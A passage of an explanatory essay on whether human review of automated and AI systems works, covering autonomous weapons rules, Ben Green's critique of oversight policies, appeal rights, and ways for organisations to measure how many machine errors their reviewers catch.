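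There is a good reason for this flexibility: a commander who decides beforehand whether to use automatic mode near friendly aircraft may add much more judgement than a person who approves each interception with no time or information to check it. But such a flexible standard is also hard to violate, because if a commander's decision to switch the system on can count as enough judgement, almost any arrangement might qualify.

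The directive's more specific requirements are probably more useful. They include realistic testing, training, displays that trained operators can readily understand, clear feedback on the system's status, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and measures to reduce unintended attacks. Several of these address failures behind the Patriot shootdowns.

The directive also requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks are exempt. Patriot and Aegis largely fit this description. The exemption is understandable for weapons that have been in service for decades, but the exempt systems also give their supervisors the least time to catch errors.

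A decision-support system such as Maven is not a weapon system, so the directive does little to regulate how carefully people check its recommendations. Other military rules and the law of war still apply, but they did not ensure that anyone checked what the building in Minab was.

### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some banned fully automated decisions, some told officials they could overrule the software, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argued that these policies assume people can tell good recommendations from bad ones, which the evidence suggests they mostly cannot do.

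Ineffective human review wastes money, and Green thinks it also does harm, because the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt systems they could not otherwise defend. An agency can answer complaints about an unreliable algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame that official.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish had already named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The human operator of an automated system takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, even if they had little control over the system.

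Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight it relies on will work. The public or its representatives should then have a chance to review that case before the agency adopts the system. This puts the burden on the agency rather than on the person who has to catch the system's mistakes.

The evidence since then mostly supports Green's doubts about people's ability, though not in every setting. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. But the combination tended to do better when people were more accurate than the AI on their own. The evidence therefore doesn't justify assuming that oversight always fails or always works.

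Green's claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because we would need to know which systems governments would have rejected if they could not promise human review. But institutions do use the argument. The IDF answered criticism of Lavender partly by describing the analysts and commanders who must approve each target. That would be a good answer if the approvals worked as described, but Green argues that the public has to take this on trust.

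### Accountability and appeal

A reviewer can be useful without catching many errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price list other reasons to involve a person, such as to take responsibility, explain a decision, treat someone with respect, or slow the process down. They argue that lawmakers should specify which of these they want, because each requires a different kind of person with different powers.

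Appeal is probably the strongest of these reasons, because it can bring in new evidence. A woman refused a loan by a bank's software may know that it confused her with somebody else, which the official who reviewed the original decision could not have known. EU data protection law gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions the right to obtain a human review and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so a lender cannot necessarily avoid the rule by having an employee sign the refusal letter.

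But appeals help only the people who make them. KFF, an American health research organisation, found that when private insurers in the Medicare programme refused treatment in 2023, patients appealed only 11.7% of the refusals. The insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those they reviewed on appeal. This suggests that many wrong refusals stand because nobody challenges them. We can't conclude that most refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. The figures also don't separate decisions made with software from other decisions.

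Appeal is also useless against harm that is immediate and permanent. Nobody could appeal against the missile that hit Flight 655, and a suspected militant in Gaza did not know he was on a list. The check has to work before such harm is done. Accountability afterwards may still make commanders more careful next time, but only if investigators can find out who decided what and the person they hold responsible had the power to decide otherwise.

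The reply to Green therefore holds for some decisions, provided that the organisation is honest about what the reviewer is for. A clerk who hears appeals can be valuable even if they never prevent an initial mistake. But the reply does not justify telling the public that a system is safe because a person approves its output.

### Showing that a review works

An organisation that makes this claim should be able to say how many errors its reviewers catch, which an approval rate cannot show.

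An organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch machine errors by planting errors in their normal work without telling them which cases are tests. It has to stop anyone from acting on the planted errors. Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate. A reviewer who catches 8 out of 10 might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%, while catching 80 out of 100 narrows the range to about 71% to 87%. The organisation also has to record how many correct outputs reviewers reject, or it will reward people who reject everything.

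Planted errors only show how well reviewers catch the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. To find others, the organisation can take a random sample of approved cases and have people investigate them again, with more time and different sources. If they find no errors in 300 cases, the true rate among approvals is probably below 1%. An error rate just under 1% might be very good for spelling corrections but far too high for air strikes. If the second team relies on the same database as the original reviewers, it may find no errors even when there are many.

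Outcomes, such as the cancers diagnosed between screenings in Sweden, provide another check. They take time to collect, and an organisation has to look for them. The Israeli military reportedly stopped checking the results of strikes on junior militants.

Finally, the organisation should compare human review with the alternatives, such as improving the machine, restricting what it can do, or screening its actions automatically, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do for coding agents. The fairest test assigns cases at random to each option and measures the results. If a machine is too dangerous to run unreviewed, the organisation can record what the machine would have done, without letting it act, and compare that with the reviewers' decisions. If the reviewers stop as many good outputs as bad ones, adding more reviewers of the same kind will not help. The reviewers need more time, better evidence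 or the power to reject outputs, and if the organisation cannot provide these, it should not count their approval as a safeguard.
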